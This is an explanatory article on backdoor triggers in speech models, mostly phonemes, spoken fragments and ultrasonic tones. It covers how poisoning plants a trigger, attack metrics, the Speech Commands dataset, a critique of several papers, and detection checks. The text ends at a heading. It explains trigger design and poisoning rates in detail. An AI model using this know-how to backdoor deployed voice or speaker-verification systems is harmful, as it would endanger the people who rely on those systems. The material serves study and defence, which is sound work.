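# Phonemes and other sounds as backdoor triggers in speech models

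## What is a backdoor in a speech model?

A backdoor in a speech model is a hidden behaviour that the model learns in training and that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. The model otherwise works as its owner expects, so it recognises a recording of the word "go" as "go". If the same recording contains the trigger, the model outputs something the attacker chose in advance, such as "stop". The trigger can be a sound mixed into the recording, such as a tone or a short piece of speech, or a change to the speech itself, such as a higher pitch.

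The idea comes from image recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of US road signs that was almost as accurate on ordinary signs as one without a backdoor, but classified a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed limit sign. Researchers have since built backdoors into models that recognise commands, identify speakers and transcribe sentences. In *STEP*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that speech models are now used in voice controls for cars and identity checks for financial services, where a wrong output can do harm.

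### From sound to predicted word

Suppose someone says "left" to a device that recognizes a few spoken commands. The microphone produces a waveform, a list of numbers that track air pressure over time. At a sampling rate of 16 kHz, one second of speech is 16,000 numbers.

Few speech models work on that list directly. Software usually cuts it into short overlapping frames and computes how much energy each frame has at each frequency. It then pools the frequencies into bands whose widths follow the mel scale, a scale of pitch on which equal steps sound equally large to listeners. A common formula converts a frequency *f* in hertz to mels:

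m = 2595 × log₁₀(1 + f / 700)

By this formula, the step from 1,000 to 2,000 hertz covers about 520 mels, while the step from 7,000 to 8,000 hertz covers only about 140. The bands are therefore narrow at low frequencies, where the ear separates pitches well, and wide at high ones. The result is a mel-spectrogram, a picture with time along one side, frequency along the other, and energy shown as brightness, usually on a logarithmic scale. It leaves out phase, the point each wave has reached in its cycle at a given moment. *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* (López-Espejo, Tan and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, found systems with 20 to 128 bands and little sign that the exact number matters.

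A neural network takes this picture and returns a probability for each of its classes, and the probabilities add up to 1. López-Espejo and colleagues give an example of a network with four classes: "right", "left", other speech, and silence or noise. For a clip of "left", it gives "left" a probability of 0.8. The device chooses the class with the highest probability. In a network that also has a "stop" class, an attacker who wants "stop" instead of "left" only has to make the probability of "stop" the highest.

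A device that listens all day runs the network repeatedly on a moving window of sound. The network can count a word twice if it falls in two overlapping windows, or miss it if it is split between two separate windows, so the device needs another stage of software to smooth the sequence of outputs. Most backdoor experiments omit this stage and classify single clips that each contain one whole word.

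Keyword spotting is the task of sorting a short recording into one of a fixed list of words. Phones and smart speakers use it to catch phrases like "Hey Siri". The detector has to run on the device, because continuously sending audio to a server would be costly and would put the owner's privacy at risk (Warden, 2018, *Speech Commands*). It therefore has to be small. *Advances in Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* (Garai and Samui, 2025) describes target devices with less than 2 megabytes of flash memory.

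Full transcription usually starts after the device detects the keyword. The device then streams the audio to a server, where a much larger model transcribes whole sentences. Because this model produces a sequence of words rather than choosing from a list, an attacker can try to make it output an entire false sentence.

Speaker recognition means working out who is talking, regardless of what they say. *GDBack* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines two forms of it. Speaker identification assigns a recording to one of a set of enrolled people, and speaker verification decides whether a recording matches the identity someone claims. Many of these models also start from a spectrogram, though some, such as the RawNet3 model in *GDBack*'s experiments, take the raw waveform.

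A phoneme is the smallest unit of sound that distinguishes one word from another in a language. "No" and "go", for example, differ only in their first phoneme. The number of phonemes in a word often differs from the number of letters. "Right" has five letters but three phonemes, and "off" has three letters but two phonemes. A syllable is a larger unit of speech built around a vowel. "Stop" has four phonemes in one syllable, while "seven" and "happy" have two syllables each. Either a phoneme or a syllable can serve as a trigger.

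### How poisoning plants a backdoor

The usual way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. Write the clean training set as D, a collection of N pairs (x, y), where x is a recording and y its correct label. The attacker picks three things: a subset S of n pairs, a target label t, and a trigger function T that takes a recording and returns the same recording with the trigger in it. Each pair (x, y) in S then gives way to the pair (T(x), t), so that the victim trains on

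D′ = (D without S) ∪ {(T(x), t) for every (x, y) in S}

Xiong and colleagues use this definition for speaker identification, and it also applies to keyword spotting without changes. In *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2024) give a slightly more general version, which adds a second function that maps each original label to a new one. An attacker could use this function to change "yes" to "no" and "left" to "right". Most speech experiments use the simpler case, in which every recording with the trigger is assigned the same target label.

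Training then runs as it would on clean data. It adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the total error over D′, treating the altered pairs like any others. Suppose the target is "stop". The altered recordings contain words such as "go", "yes" and "seven", in many voices, but all are labelled "stop". They share the trigger, so a network that links the trigger to "stop" makes fewer errors. The network also learns the ordinary differences between words, because it needs them to label the unaltered recordings. Gu and colleagues illustrate the result as two networks, one that does the real task and one that detects the trigger, joined by a final layer that lets the second override the first. The attacker cannot add a separate network if the victim has fixed the design, but training on poisoned data produces a single set of weights that does both tasks.

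The same account explains why ordinary testing misses the backdoor. A careful customer tests the finished model on recordings they held back and rejects it if its accuracy falls below some threshold. None of those recordings contains the trigger, so the backdoored model passes. By contrast, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says developers can usually detect cruder poisoning, which simply makes a model worse, from normal accuracy figures. The false labels are a more promising clue to a backdoor, since anyone who plays an altered clip will hear "go" under the label "stop". Clean-label poisoning removes that clue because the attacker leaves the labels correct.

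### Backdoors and adversarial examples

Backdoors and adversarial examples both make a model give a wrong answer to an input that seems normal, and people often confuse them. To make an adversarial example, an attacker takes a trained model, which may be free of backdoors, and searches for a small change to one input that leads to a wrong answer, often by querying the model many times. Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to bugs in a model nobody has tampered with, whereas an attacker puts a backdoor there deliberately.

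A backdoor attacker does most of the work before the model is in use. After that, the attacker already knows the trigger and can apply it to any recording without a search. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, count this as a practical advantage over adversarial examples, because searching for one takes time and is often too slow to do live. But according to NIST, backdoor poisoning is the only kind of attack in the literature that requires control over both training data and test data. Someone has to plant the association during training, and later someone has to get the trigger into the sound the model receives.

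A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that fools a model on many different inputs, so in use it looks much like a backdoor trigger. But it exploits weaknesses the model already had, and fixing those weaknesses may not remove a backdoor. Li and colleagues even cite experiments in which training a model to resist adversarial examples made it more vulnerable to backdoors.

### What the attacker controls

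How much an attacker can do depends on what the victim takes from outsiders. Li and colleagues set out three levels of access.

An attacker who supplies data can alter only the recordings and labels. The victim chooses the network, trains it, and can inspect the data beforehand. This is the weakest attacker, and the definition of poisoning above requires only this level of access.

An attacker who controls training, such as a dishonest cloud provider, can also change how the training runs. The customer sends the provider clean data and a network design and gets back a trained model. The provider has to keep to that design because the customer would notice a different one, but the customer cannot see which recordings were used in training. The customer can still modify the returned model, for example by training it further on a small set of trusted recordings.

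An attacker who supplies a finished model controls everything until the victim starts using it. A victim who has the model's files can still train it further on clean recordings, but one who only sends sound to the model over the internet can control only that sound.

An attack that needs only the data also works for someone who controls the training or supplies the whole model. A defence that needs only the finished model can be used by any victim. Papers on speech often use a coarser division, which Wang and colleagues follow, between "gray-box" attackers who can only poison data and "white-box" attackers who control training or the model's design. Some set-ups fall in between. In *Fake the Real*, Ye, Mao and colleagues (2023) imagine an attacker who works for a training provider, as a white-box attacker might, and can change recordings and labels but not the network or the training settings.

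Practitioners often use models trained by others. In the survey reported in *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), 48.1% of practitioners said they fine-tune third-party models, meaning they train them further on their own data, and only 24.3% said they use no third-party models. This gives attackers an opportunity, though the survey does not show that they use it. Fine-tuning does not necessarily remove a backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored US road sign model to recognise Swedish signs, the new model's accuracy still fell by 25% on average when the trigger was in the picture.

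### Measuring an attack

Three numbers describe almost every experiment in this field.

- The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, n / N.
- Clean accuracy is the share of test recordings without the trigger that the model classifies correctly.
- The attack success rate is the share of triggered test recordings that get the attacker's target label. The test recordings that count are those whose true label is something else.

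An attacker wants a low poisoning rate, which leaves less to find, and high values for both other measures.

Suppose a company collects 10,000 clips, 1,000 for each of ten command words. An attacker takes 100 clips of words other than "stop", adds the trigger to each and relabels them "stop". The poisoning rate is 100 / 10,000, or 1%. This understates the effect on the "stop" class, which now has 1,100 clips, about 9% of them mislabeled.

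The company tests the trained model on 1,000 new clips, 100 per word. The model gets 960 right, so its clean accuracy is 96%. A researcher who knows the trigger then adds it to the 900 test clips of the nine words other than "stop", and the model classifies 855 of them as "stop". The attack success rate is 855 / 900, or 95%.

That calculation has to exclude the 100 test clips of "stop". The model should answer "stop" for them with or without the trigger, so they would count as successes that the attack didn't cause. The table shows how much including them would distort the result, assuming for simplicity that the model makes no ordinary mistakes on the triggered clips.

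| Effect of the trigger on other words | "Stop" clips left out | "Stop" clips counted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 900 (0%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Works half the time | 450 of 900 (50%) | 550 of 1,000 (55%) |
| Works 95% of the time | 855 of 900 (95%) | 955 of 1,000 (95.5%) |

A useless trigger would score 10%, or 50% if there were only two classes of equal size. The distortion shrinks as the attack gets stronger, so it matters most for weak attacks and for tests of whether a defence has reduced the success rate to zero. Xiong and colleagues leave out the target speaker's recordings for this reason. Even then, the success rate can include a few ordinary classification errors. One of their backdoored models assigned 0.2% of other people's untriggered recordings to the target speaker.

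A model's clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy on inputs without the trigger, is a poor way to detect a backdoor. Across six combinations of dataset and model, Xiong and colleagues found that the largest gap in clean accuracy between a backdoored model and its clean counterpart was 1.54 percentage points, and in that case the backdoored model was more accurate. Differences of this size can come from chance in training. A customer who has only the one model also has nothing to compare it with.

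### The Speech Commands dataset

Much of the research on spoken commands uses Google's public Speech Commands dataset, which Warden assembled to train and compare small keyword-spotting models. The second version has 105,829 recordings of 35 words by 2,618 speakers. Each recording contains a single word, lasts one second or less, and is sampled at 16 kHz. The first version, from August 2017, had 64,727 recordings by 1,881 speakers, so results on the two versions are not directly comparable.

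The words include the digits from zero to nine and ten basic commands: yes, no, up, down, left, right, on, off, stop and go. The second version added backward, forward, follow and learn. The rest mainly test whether a model can ignore words that are not commands: bed, bird, cat, dog, happy, house, Marvin, Sheila, tree, visual and wow. Warden chose some of these, such as "tree", because they sound like a target word. Some words have more clips than others, with around 4,000 for "yes" and under 1,600 for "forward".

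Volunteers made most of the recordings through a web page, on their own phones and laptops, so the clips have everyday background noise and the sound quality of cheap microphones. Automatic filters removed the quietest files. One paid worker then listened to each remaining clip and typed the word, and Warden dropped the clips where the answer did not match the label. This is a reasonable check for wrong words, such as a "go" filed under "stop", but nobody was listening for a faint extra sound behind a correctly labelled word. The licence also lets anyone copy and redistribute the collection, so a user who downloads it from somewhere other than the original source has to trust whoever made the copy.

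An experiment by Ye and colleagues illustrates the three measures on this dataset. They trained on 90% of the second version and poisoned 1% of those clips, roughly 950, with a trigger that changed the speaker's voice. In one standard network, clean accuracy fell from 98.01% to 97.59%, and the attack success rate was 99.04%.

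## How can a phoneme or syllable act as a trigger?

A phoneme or syllable can act as a trigger in three ways. An attacker can choose a phoneme that people already say, so that ordinary speech containing it activates the backdoor. The attacker can instead replace one phoneme with another, so that "stop" becomes "stob", or add a short spoken fragment, such as a quiet "ba" near the end of the recording.

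The evidence is most detailed for added fragments, which a recent experiment tested. For the other designs, *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on audio and video models, describes one attack that uses existing phonemes and one that replaces them, but gives no measurements for either.

### A phoneme already in the words

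In a model that transcribes sentences, the trigger could be the consonant in the middle of "visual" and "measure". The attacker finds the training recordings that contain this consonant and changes their labels to the output they want, but leaves the audio unaltered. The model then makes fewer errors in training if it produces that output whenever the consonant occurs, whatever else the person says. The recordings still sound like normal speech, so a listener would have to compare one with its label to find anything wrong.

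*Phoneme Semantic Backdoor Attacks with Multiple Task Learning* (Xiao, Yao and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that uses certain phonemes as triggers without altering the recordings, according to a survey by Wen and colleagues. The attack combines "phoneme mixing" with multitask learning, or training one network on several tasks at once. The survey does not explain the mixing, and it gives no dataset, model, poisoning rate, attack success rate or clean accuracy. The term "phoneme mixing" suggests a trigger made of several phonemes together, which would be rarer in ordinary speech than any one of them.

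The tasks are to classify ordinary speech correctly and to give the attacker's output when the trigger is present. To balance them, Xiao and colleagues use the multiple gradient descent algorithm, which Yao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *SPBA*, also apply to speech backdoors. For each task *i*, training computes a gradient gᵢ, the direction of change in the network's internal numbers that would raise that task's error fastest. Ordinary training adds the gradients together and takes a small step the opposite way. The algorithm first looks for weights λᵢ, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

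minimise ‖λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + … + λₖgₖ‖²

In a network with only two adjustable numbers, the gradient might be (3, 0) for ordinary speech and (0, 1) for the backdoor. Adding them gives (3, 1), and a small step against that direction lowers the error on ordinary speech nine times as fast as the error on the backdoor. The algorithm instead weights the two gradients by 0.1 and 0.9, which gives (0.3, 0.9). A small step against this direction lowers both errors at the same rate.

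This helps when one task dominates the other, but not when the tasks contradict each other. If two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, their shortest combination is zero and no step improves both tasks. A trigger that is already in the words brings training close to this conflict, because the ordinary task requires the model to output "visual" when it hears "visual", while the backdoor requires a different output.

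In *SPBA*, where the triggers are voices and emotions, each trigger needed 250 to 350 altered recordings without the algorithm and 90 to 130 with it. Balancing can thus reduce the number of altered recordings an attacker needs to plant several backdoors at once, but these results are not evidence about phonemes. The algorithm also requires more access than data poisoning does, because someone who only supplies recordings and labels cannot decide how the victim combines gradients. Wen and colleagues therefore classify phoneme mixing as an attack that manipulates the training process.

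The contradiction is easy to see in keyword spotting, because every clip of a word has roughly the same phonemes. The table shows how many Speech Commands words contain each of two common English consonants and two rare ones. The counts follow American dictionary pronunciations rather than spelling, so "three" does not count as having a t sound.

| Sound | Words that contain it | Number out of 35 |
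|---|---|---|
| n, as in "no" | one, seven, nine, no, down, on, learn, Marvin | 8 |
| t, as in "two" | two, eight, left, right, stop, cat, tree | 7 |
| th, as in "three" | three | 1 |
| Middle consonant of "visual" | visual | 1 |

If the n sound were the trigger and "stop" the target, a backdoor that always worked would make the model label all eight words in the first row as "stop". On a customer's ordinary test with equal numbers of clips per word, the model could then get at most 27 of 35 words right, or 77%, which no customer would accept from a model of this kind.

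Using the consonant in "visual" as the trigger would reduce accuracy much less. The model could still get 34 of 35 words right, or 97%, although a breakdown by word would show that it never recognised "visual". In many experiments, even that breakdown would miss the failure because "visual" is grouped with other words. Wang and colleagues, for example, use a common version of the task with 12 classes: ten commands, silence, and a single class for all other words. "Visual" is one of 25 words in the last class, so a model that labelled it "go" would get about 4% of that class wrong.

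This design also complicates the measurement of clean accuracy. Researchers usually exclude recordings that contain the trigger, which here means every clip of "visual", so the result would show no loss. Accuracy on all ordinary speech is more useful, because a customer who doesn't know about the trigger wouldn't exclude any recordings.

An attacker has more options with sentences than with single commands, because a rare phoneme appears in only some sentences. Research on speakers' voices gives good evidence that a model can learn a trigger already present in natural speech. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) poisoned speech models during fine-tuning so that one person's natural voice activated the backdoor. The attack worked on recordings of that person that were not in the training data, for several different target speakers, and after common kinds of sound degradation.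 The attacker did not need access to the audio once the model was in use.

A defender with a transcript and a pronouncing dictionary can list the utterances that contain a given phoneme. The same method can't find a voice used as a trigger because, as Krčo and colleagues point out, a voice leaves no trace in a transcript.

### One phoneme replaced by another

In *Phoneme Substitution*, Xiong, Xing and Wen (2024) edit the recording itself. According to the survey by Wen and colleagues, the attack uses a strategy to choose phonemes and covertly replace them in the poisoned recordings, relying on the idea that people are less sensitive to consonants. The survey gives no dataset, model, poisoning rate, success rate, clean accuracy or listener results.

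An attacker could change the final p in a clip of "stop" to a b and label the clip "go". The vowel, the opening consonants and the speaker's voice stay the same. A listener will probably hear a slightly odd "stop", since the sentence or situation usually makes the intended word clear, but the altered consonant gives the model a small, consistent cue. If the mel-spectrogram has a new frame every 10 milliseconds, a one-second clip has about 100 frames, and a 50-millisecond consonant fills about five of them.

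The edited word must not become another word the model is trained to recognise. Changing the first consonant of "no" can give "go", and changing the first consonant of "three" to a t gives "tree". Both "go" and "tree" are in Speech Commands, where many correctly labelled clips would train the model to recognise them as ordinary words. An attacker therefore needs replacements that produce non-words, like "stob", or words outside the dataset. This is harder in full transcription, where "cat" can become "cap", "cab" or "can", and an accurate model should transcribe the new word.

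It is also hard to know what a model has learned from such clips. It may have learned the unusual phoneme, but it could also lower its error by detecting traces that the shared editing process can leave, such as a small jump in volume, a break in the background noise or the texture of synthetic speech. An experimenter can test for this by replacing a phoneme with another recording of the same phoneme, so that "stop" remains "stop". If the backdoor still fires, the model has learned the edit. The experimenter can also have people say "stob" naturally. If the backdoor fires then, the model has learned at least something about the phoneme.

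A speaker can't activate a backdoor that responds to the edit rather than the phoneme, and a defender might remove the edit by re-recording or compressing the sound. If the backdoor responds to the phoneme itself, anyone who can pronounce it could activate the backdoor, even without knowing it.

### A short spoken fragment added to the recording

An added fragment is the simplest trigger for a model to learn, because the attacker can use exactly the same sound every time and the model needs to recognise only one pattern. The original words stay whole, and the added sound may be obvious to listeners, pass for someone talking in the background, or be too quiet to notice.

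The most detailed experiment on spoken fragments concerns emotion recognition, in which a model labels speech as, say, happy, sad or angry. In *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning*, Huang, Xie and Zhang (2026) used a text-to-speech system to make a snippet of neutral speech about a tenth as long as the average recording. They mixed the snippet in quietly near the end of recordings, which they relabelled as "angry". They then used the resulting data to fine-tune four widely used speech models that had already learned general features of speech from large collections of audio.

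The team tested four collections of emotional speech: ANAD (Arabic, three emotions), CaFE (French, seven), CASIA (Mandarin, six) and the JL Corpus (English, ten). The Arabic recordings are natural speech and the rest are acted. The team altered between 10% and 100% of the training recordings and repeated each run three times. The table shows the attack success rate with 60% altered.

| Dataset | data2vec | UniSpeech-SAT | wav2vec 2.0 | WavLM | Average |
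|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANAD (Arabic) | 100.0% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 88.0% | 96.0% |
| CaFE (French) | 74.1% | 87.9% | 75.9% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| CASIA (Mandarin) | 45.8% | 50.0% | 55.6% | 37.5% | 47.2% |
| JL Corpus (English) | 88.2% | 77.8% | 82.6% | 66.0% | 78.7% |

The averages in the last column are calculated from the individual results. The paper's text gives higher averages for all four datasets, such as 53.1% for CASIA, which do not match its table.

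Sixty per cent is a very high poisoning rate. Ye and colleagues altered 1% of the clips in Speech Commands and reached a success rate of 99.04% with a voice trigger. In a dataset with six equal classes, relabelling a random 60% of recordings as "angry" would leave about two thirds of all recordings with that label instead of one sixth, which anyone who counted the labels would notice. The abstract contains the phrase "low poisoning ratios", but on the English recordings the attack reached a success rate of roughly 80% against wav2vec 2.0 only when about 40% of the training data carried the trigger. It needed about 50% for data2vec and even more for WavLM, the most resistant of the four models.

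The success rates are also inflated because they include recordings that were already angry. If CASIA's six classes are the same size and the model labels every angry recording correctly, the average success rate of 47.2% on CASIA means that the trigger changed only about 37% of the other recordings to "angry".

The success rate is almost meaningless at the highest setting, where the attacker alters every training recording. Every label is then "angry", so a network can get a perfect score by always answering "angry", whether or not it has learned to detect the trigger. On the English dataset, all four models had success rates above 90% at this setting, while their accuracy on ordinary recordings fell to between 22% and 29%.

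At poisoning rates of 60% and below, the damage to ordinary performance was modest on average. Across all 16 combinations of dataset and model, average accuracy on recordings without the trigger was 86.99% for models trained on clean data and 84.63% for backdoored ones. The average loss ranged from 0.05 percentage points on the Arabic dataset to 4.60 on the English one. The largest drop was for data2vec on English, from 77.1% to 67.6%.

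Another result is hard to reconcile with the attack's goal of making the model label triggered recordings "angry". On the French dataset, wav2vec 2.0 trained on clean data still gave the true emotion for 81.4% of triggered recordings, averaged over the seven emotions, so the snippet alone did little harm. With the backdoor, that average fell to about 2.0%. But "angry" is one of the seven emotions, so an attack that always produced "angry" would get every angry recording right, and the average would be 14%. An average of 2.0% means the model gave "angry" for at most 14% of the triggered angry recordings. This result shows that the trigger badly disrupts the model, but does not show that it reliably produces the attacker's chosen label.

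Huang and colleagues describe the snippet as imperceptible, but they report no listening test. They also don't separate the effect of the snippet's phonemes from the effects of its synthetic voice, volume and position. A researcher could test whether the phonemes matter by playing the same syllables in a different voice, and different syllables in the same voice, to see which activate the backdoor. Without that comparison, the experiment is evidence about a fixed fragment of synthetic speech, not about phonemes in particular.

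### CuckooAttack

*CuckooAttack* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2025), which targets systems that transcribe speech, may combine phonemes with added sound in another way. Later papers disagree about how it works. Wang and colleagues describe an adaptive method of inserting triggers "based on a phoneme-level auxiliary dataset", meaning a separate set of speech data, and group it with attacks that need only poisoned data. Xiong and colleagues also cite it as an example of phoneme-level triggers.

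*Pmeta-TLA* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead describes *CuckooAttack* as using natural sound templates as triggers, with its own technique for selecting the most effective noises. Both descriptions could be true if the attack uses phoneme data to decide where or how to insert a natural sound, but none of these sources says so, and none gives a success rate, poisoning rate or clean accuracy for the attack. The safest classification is that *CuckooAttack* uses phonemes somewhere in making its trigger, and that the audible trigger may or may not be a phoneme.

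Wang and colleagues tested their detector on seven attacks, with triggers such as tones, pitch changes and room echo. None of the attacks used a phoneme as the trigger, so the results do not show whether the detector would catch *CuckooAttack* or phoneme substitution.

### How neighbouring sounds and speakers change a phoneme

Unlike a tone from a generator, a spoken phoneme varies each time it is produced, partly because of coarticulation, the way neighbouring sounds alter each other. Speakers begin to shape the mouth for the next sound before they have finished the current one. In "two", the lips are already rounded for the vowel during the t. In "tree", the r draws the t further back in the mouth, and many people say something close to "chree".

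A phoneme's position in the word also affects how it sounds. The t in "two" ends in a puff of air that the t in "stop" lacks. At the end of "cat" or "right", some speakers stop the air with the tongue and never audibly release it, and others replace the t with a catch in the throat. English speakers hear all of these as t, but they can look quite different on a mel-spectrogram.

This problem affects each trigger design differently. If the trigger is a phoneme already in the words, the training examples have to cover its variants. A model that has seen altered labels only on "nine" may link the attacker's output to an n followed by a long i, and then fail to respond to "down". Models can learn a trigger that varies. Xiong and colleagues built a backdoor around a filter whose effect differs in every recording, and the speaker identification models still learned what those effects had in common.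 But the filter applies the same mathematical operation each time, and the variants of a phoneme have nothing that exact in common.

When an attacker replaces a phoneme, the surrounding sounds still carry traces of the old one. English speakers, for example, make a vowel longer before b than before p. If the attacker pastes a b over the p in a recording of "stop", the vowel is too short for a b and the transition into the consonant still suggests a p, so a listener may still hear "stop". The model may learn to respond to this mismatch, in which case a person who says "stob" naturally, with the longer vowel, might not activate the backdoor. Synthesising the whole word again avoids the mismatch but slightly changes everything else in the recording.

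Coarticulation has little effect on an added fragment, because the attacker can reuse one recording of it. If someone instead tries to activate the backdoor by saying the syllable live, its sound changes as it blends with the words around it.

The sound of a phoneme also depends on the speaker. A longer vocal tract gives lower resonances, so the same vowel has its energy at different frequencies when a child, a woman or a man says it. Accents change which phonemes a word contains. In most American accents, ten of the Speech Commands words contain an r sound: zero, three, four, right, backward, forward, learn, bird, Marvin and tree. Most speakers in southern England pronounce the r in only four of them: zero, three, right and tree. A backdoor that responded to r would therefore affect more than twice as many of the words for a typical American user.

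Accents can also produce a sound substitution that an attacker thought was rare enough to use as a trigger. Many Londoners say "free" for "three", and many Irish speakers say something close to "tree". If the trigger were a word pronounced with f in place of th, the backdoor would fire every time some speakers said the word.

Speech Commands has enough speakers to test these effects. A good test of a phoneme trigger would measure the attack success rate separately for different neighbouring sounds, different accents, and speakers who are not in the altered recordings. A single average could hide a trigger that works perfectly in one word and hardly at all in others.

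### Accidental activation

A backdoor that responds to ordinary speech will sometimes fire when nobody intends it to. The chance depends on how often the trigger occurs. Let *p* be the share of utterances that contain it, and assume that each utterance contains it or not independently of the others. The chance that it is absent from all of *n* utterances is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that it occurs at least once is

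1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a unit occurs in 1% of utterances, the chance that it accidentally activates the backdoor at least once in 200 utterances is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Someone who gives a voice assistant ten commands a day would reach 200 in 20 days. The table gives the same calculation for other frequencies.

| Share of utterances with the trigger | At least once in 20 | At least once in 200 |
|---|---|---|
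| 10% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 18% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% |

These figures are for a backdoor that fires every time the unit occurs. With an attack success rate of 95%, the 87% falls to 85%, so even a fairly unreliable backdoor would soon be noticed.

The assumption of independence matters more, because someone who has just said "visual" is more likely than usual to say it again. If a unit still occurred in 1% of utterances but always in two consecutive ones, the chance of at least one activation in 200 utterances would be about 63%. Habits further widen the differences between users. A person who uses the same five commands every day will either activate the backdoor every day or never activate it.

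Common phonemes are poor triggers for an attacker who wants to choose when the backdoor activates, because ordinary speech would activate it too often. The n sound is in eight of the 35 Speech Commands words and in most English sentences longer than a few words. Combinations of phonemes are rarer. If two phonemes each appear in 10% of utterances, independently of each other, both appear in 1%. Adding a third independent phoneme with the same frequency lowers this to 0.1%. Phoneme mixing may be meant to make the trigger rarer in this way, if the term does mean combining phonemes. The drawback for the attacker is that a rare combination gives the model fewer natural examples to learn from in the training data.

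Everyday noises used as triggers can also activate a backdoor by accident. In *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, Xin, Lyu and Ma (2022) used ordinary sounds as triggers and achieved a success rate near 100% by poisoning 5% of the training examples. They warn that hearing the same sound in daily life would activate the backdoor, which they say makes the attack more harmful. This is true if the attacker wants to cause errors anywhere and at any time, but accidental activations could expose an attacker who wants the model to seem normal until a particular moment.

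A phoneme trigger also gives the model's owner a pattern to look for in its errors. Suppose a company tests a transcription model on 1,000 ordinary utterances, ten of which contain the trigger. Even if the model gets all ten wrong, overall accuracy falls by no more than one percentage point, which could easily be chance. Sorting the errors by phoneme would show that these ten utterances share a sound and produce the same wrong output. This check requires only transcripts and a pronouncing dictionary, but it works better for single phonemes than for combinations, because there are far more combinations to check and fewer examples of each.

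### Phoneme-level adversarial attacks

Some adversarial attacks also work with phonemes, but they leave training untouched.

Wen and colleagues describe several attacks that use phonemes or smaller units of sound. *PhantomSound*, by Guo and colleagues, targets voice assistants without access to their internal workings. It splits the desired command into phonemes and gradually injects them into a harmless recording, which requires far fewer queries to the assistant than earlier methods. *PhyTalker*, by Chen and colleagues, uses units even smaller than phonemes and compensates for distortion from loudspeakers, microphones and rooms.

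Other researchers look for noise that works on many recordings. Yin, Ma and colleagues argue that methods which treat each recording as a whole are slow and transfer poorly to the real world, so they build their "phonemic adversarial noise" from features of individual phonemes. All speech in a language uses the same few dozen phonemes, so a disturbance that affects one of them can be useful in any sentence that contains it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Phonemic Adversarial Attack against Audio Recognition in Real World*, reduce the amount of data the method needs by choosing training samples to balance how densely phonemes occur in them.

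The resulting noise is a universal adversarial perturbation, so in use it resembles a backdoor trigger. Researchers can tell the two apart by playing the same sound to a model of the same design trained on trustworthy data. An adversarial perturbation may well mislead that model too, but a backdoor trigger should have little effect, as happened when the synthetic snippet was played to the emotion model trained on clean data.

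Removing the poisoned recordings and retraining the model eliminates a phoneme backdoor, but it doesn't stop the attack in *PhantomSound*, which doesn't rely on poisoned recordings.

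## What happens when a sound is added to a spoken command?

Two early experiments on Speech Commands showed that an attacker has to alter few training clips to make an added sound work as a trigger. One used a tone too high for people to hear, and the other used everyday sounds such as rain and birdsong. Together, they measured how the attack success rate depends on the trigger's length, position and loudness and on the poisoning rate. Later experiments have changed some of the conclusions.

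### An ultrasonic tone

*Can You Hear It?* (Koffas, Xu and colleagues, 2021) used a steady 21 kHz tone, just above the range of human hearing, as the trigger. Earlier triggers for speech models were noises that a listener could notice.

A recording can hold such a tone only if its sampling rate is more than twice the tone's frequency, because capturing a wave takes more than two samples per cycle. At 16 kHz, the usual rate for speech recognition, the limit is therefore 8 kHz. A 21 kHz tone sampled at that rate would produce the same samples as a 5 kHz tone (21 − 16 = 5), which people can hear. Recording equipment normally prevents this by filtering out everything above half the sampling rate.

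Speech Commands clips are sampled at 16 kHz, so Koffas and colleagues first converted them to 44.1 kHz, which raises the highest frequency a clip can contain from 8 kHz to 22.05 kHz. Conversion adds samples but no new sound, so the clean clips stayed almost empty above 8 kHz and the trigger had almost no other sound around it in that range. The trigger would be harder to pick out in clips recorded at 44.1 kHz, because speech sounds such as "s" also have energy above 8 kHz.

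The conversion also affects who could carry out the attack. Someone who contributes a few clips to a 16 kHz collection can't put a 21 kHz tone in them. The attack requires either a victim who already records at a high sampling rate, which some public transcription services allow, or an attacker who can convert the entire training set. Koffas and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that a filter could remove the tone.

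After discarding clips shorter than one second, the team ran the experiment once with ten words (21,312 clips) and "off" as the target, and once with 30 words (58,252 clips) and "on" as the target. The networks received mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs. Software computes these from a mel-spectrogram by replacing each frame's list of band energies with numbers that describe the list's overall shape.

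Two of the three networks were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small pattern detectors across the input. The smaller had about 285,000 adjustable numbers and the larger about 6 million. The third was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads the frames in order and keeps a memory of them. It had about 181,000 adjustable numbers and an attention layer, which gives some moments more weight than others. Training starts from random values that can affect the outcome, so the team repeated every experiment 15 times.

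In the main tests on the CNNs, the team altered between 20 and 80 training clips. Eighty clips are 0.59% of the ten-word training set and 0.21% of the 30-word one. Tones of a quarter of a second or more gave high attack success rates with 20 altered clips. Tones of 20 to 80 milliseconds gave low success rates with 20 clips and much higher rates with 80. With 200 clips, success was close to perfect on both CNNs, even with 20-millisecond tones.

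The backdoor had little effect on clean accuracy. The small CNN scored 90.13% on ten words without poisoning and 90.14% with 80 altered clips. The largest drop was from 95.14% to 93.52%, for the large CNN on 30 words.

Koffas and colleagues included clips of the target word when they calculated the attack success rate, so their figures for weak triggers are somewhat too high.

### Length, position and gaps

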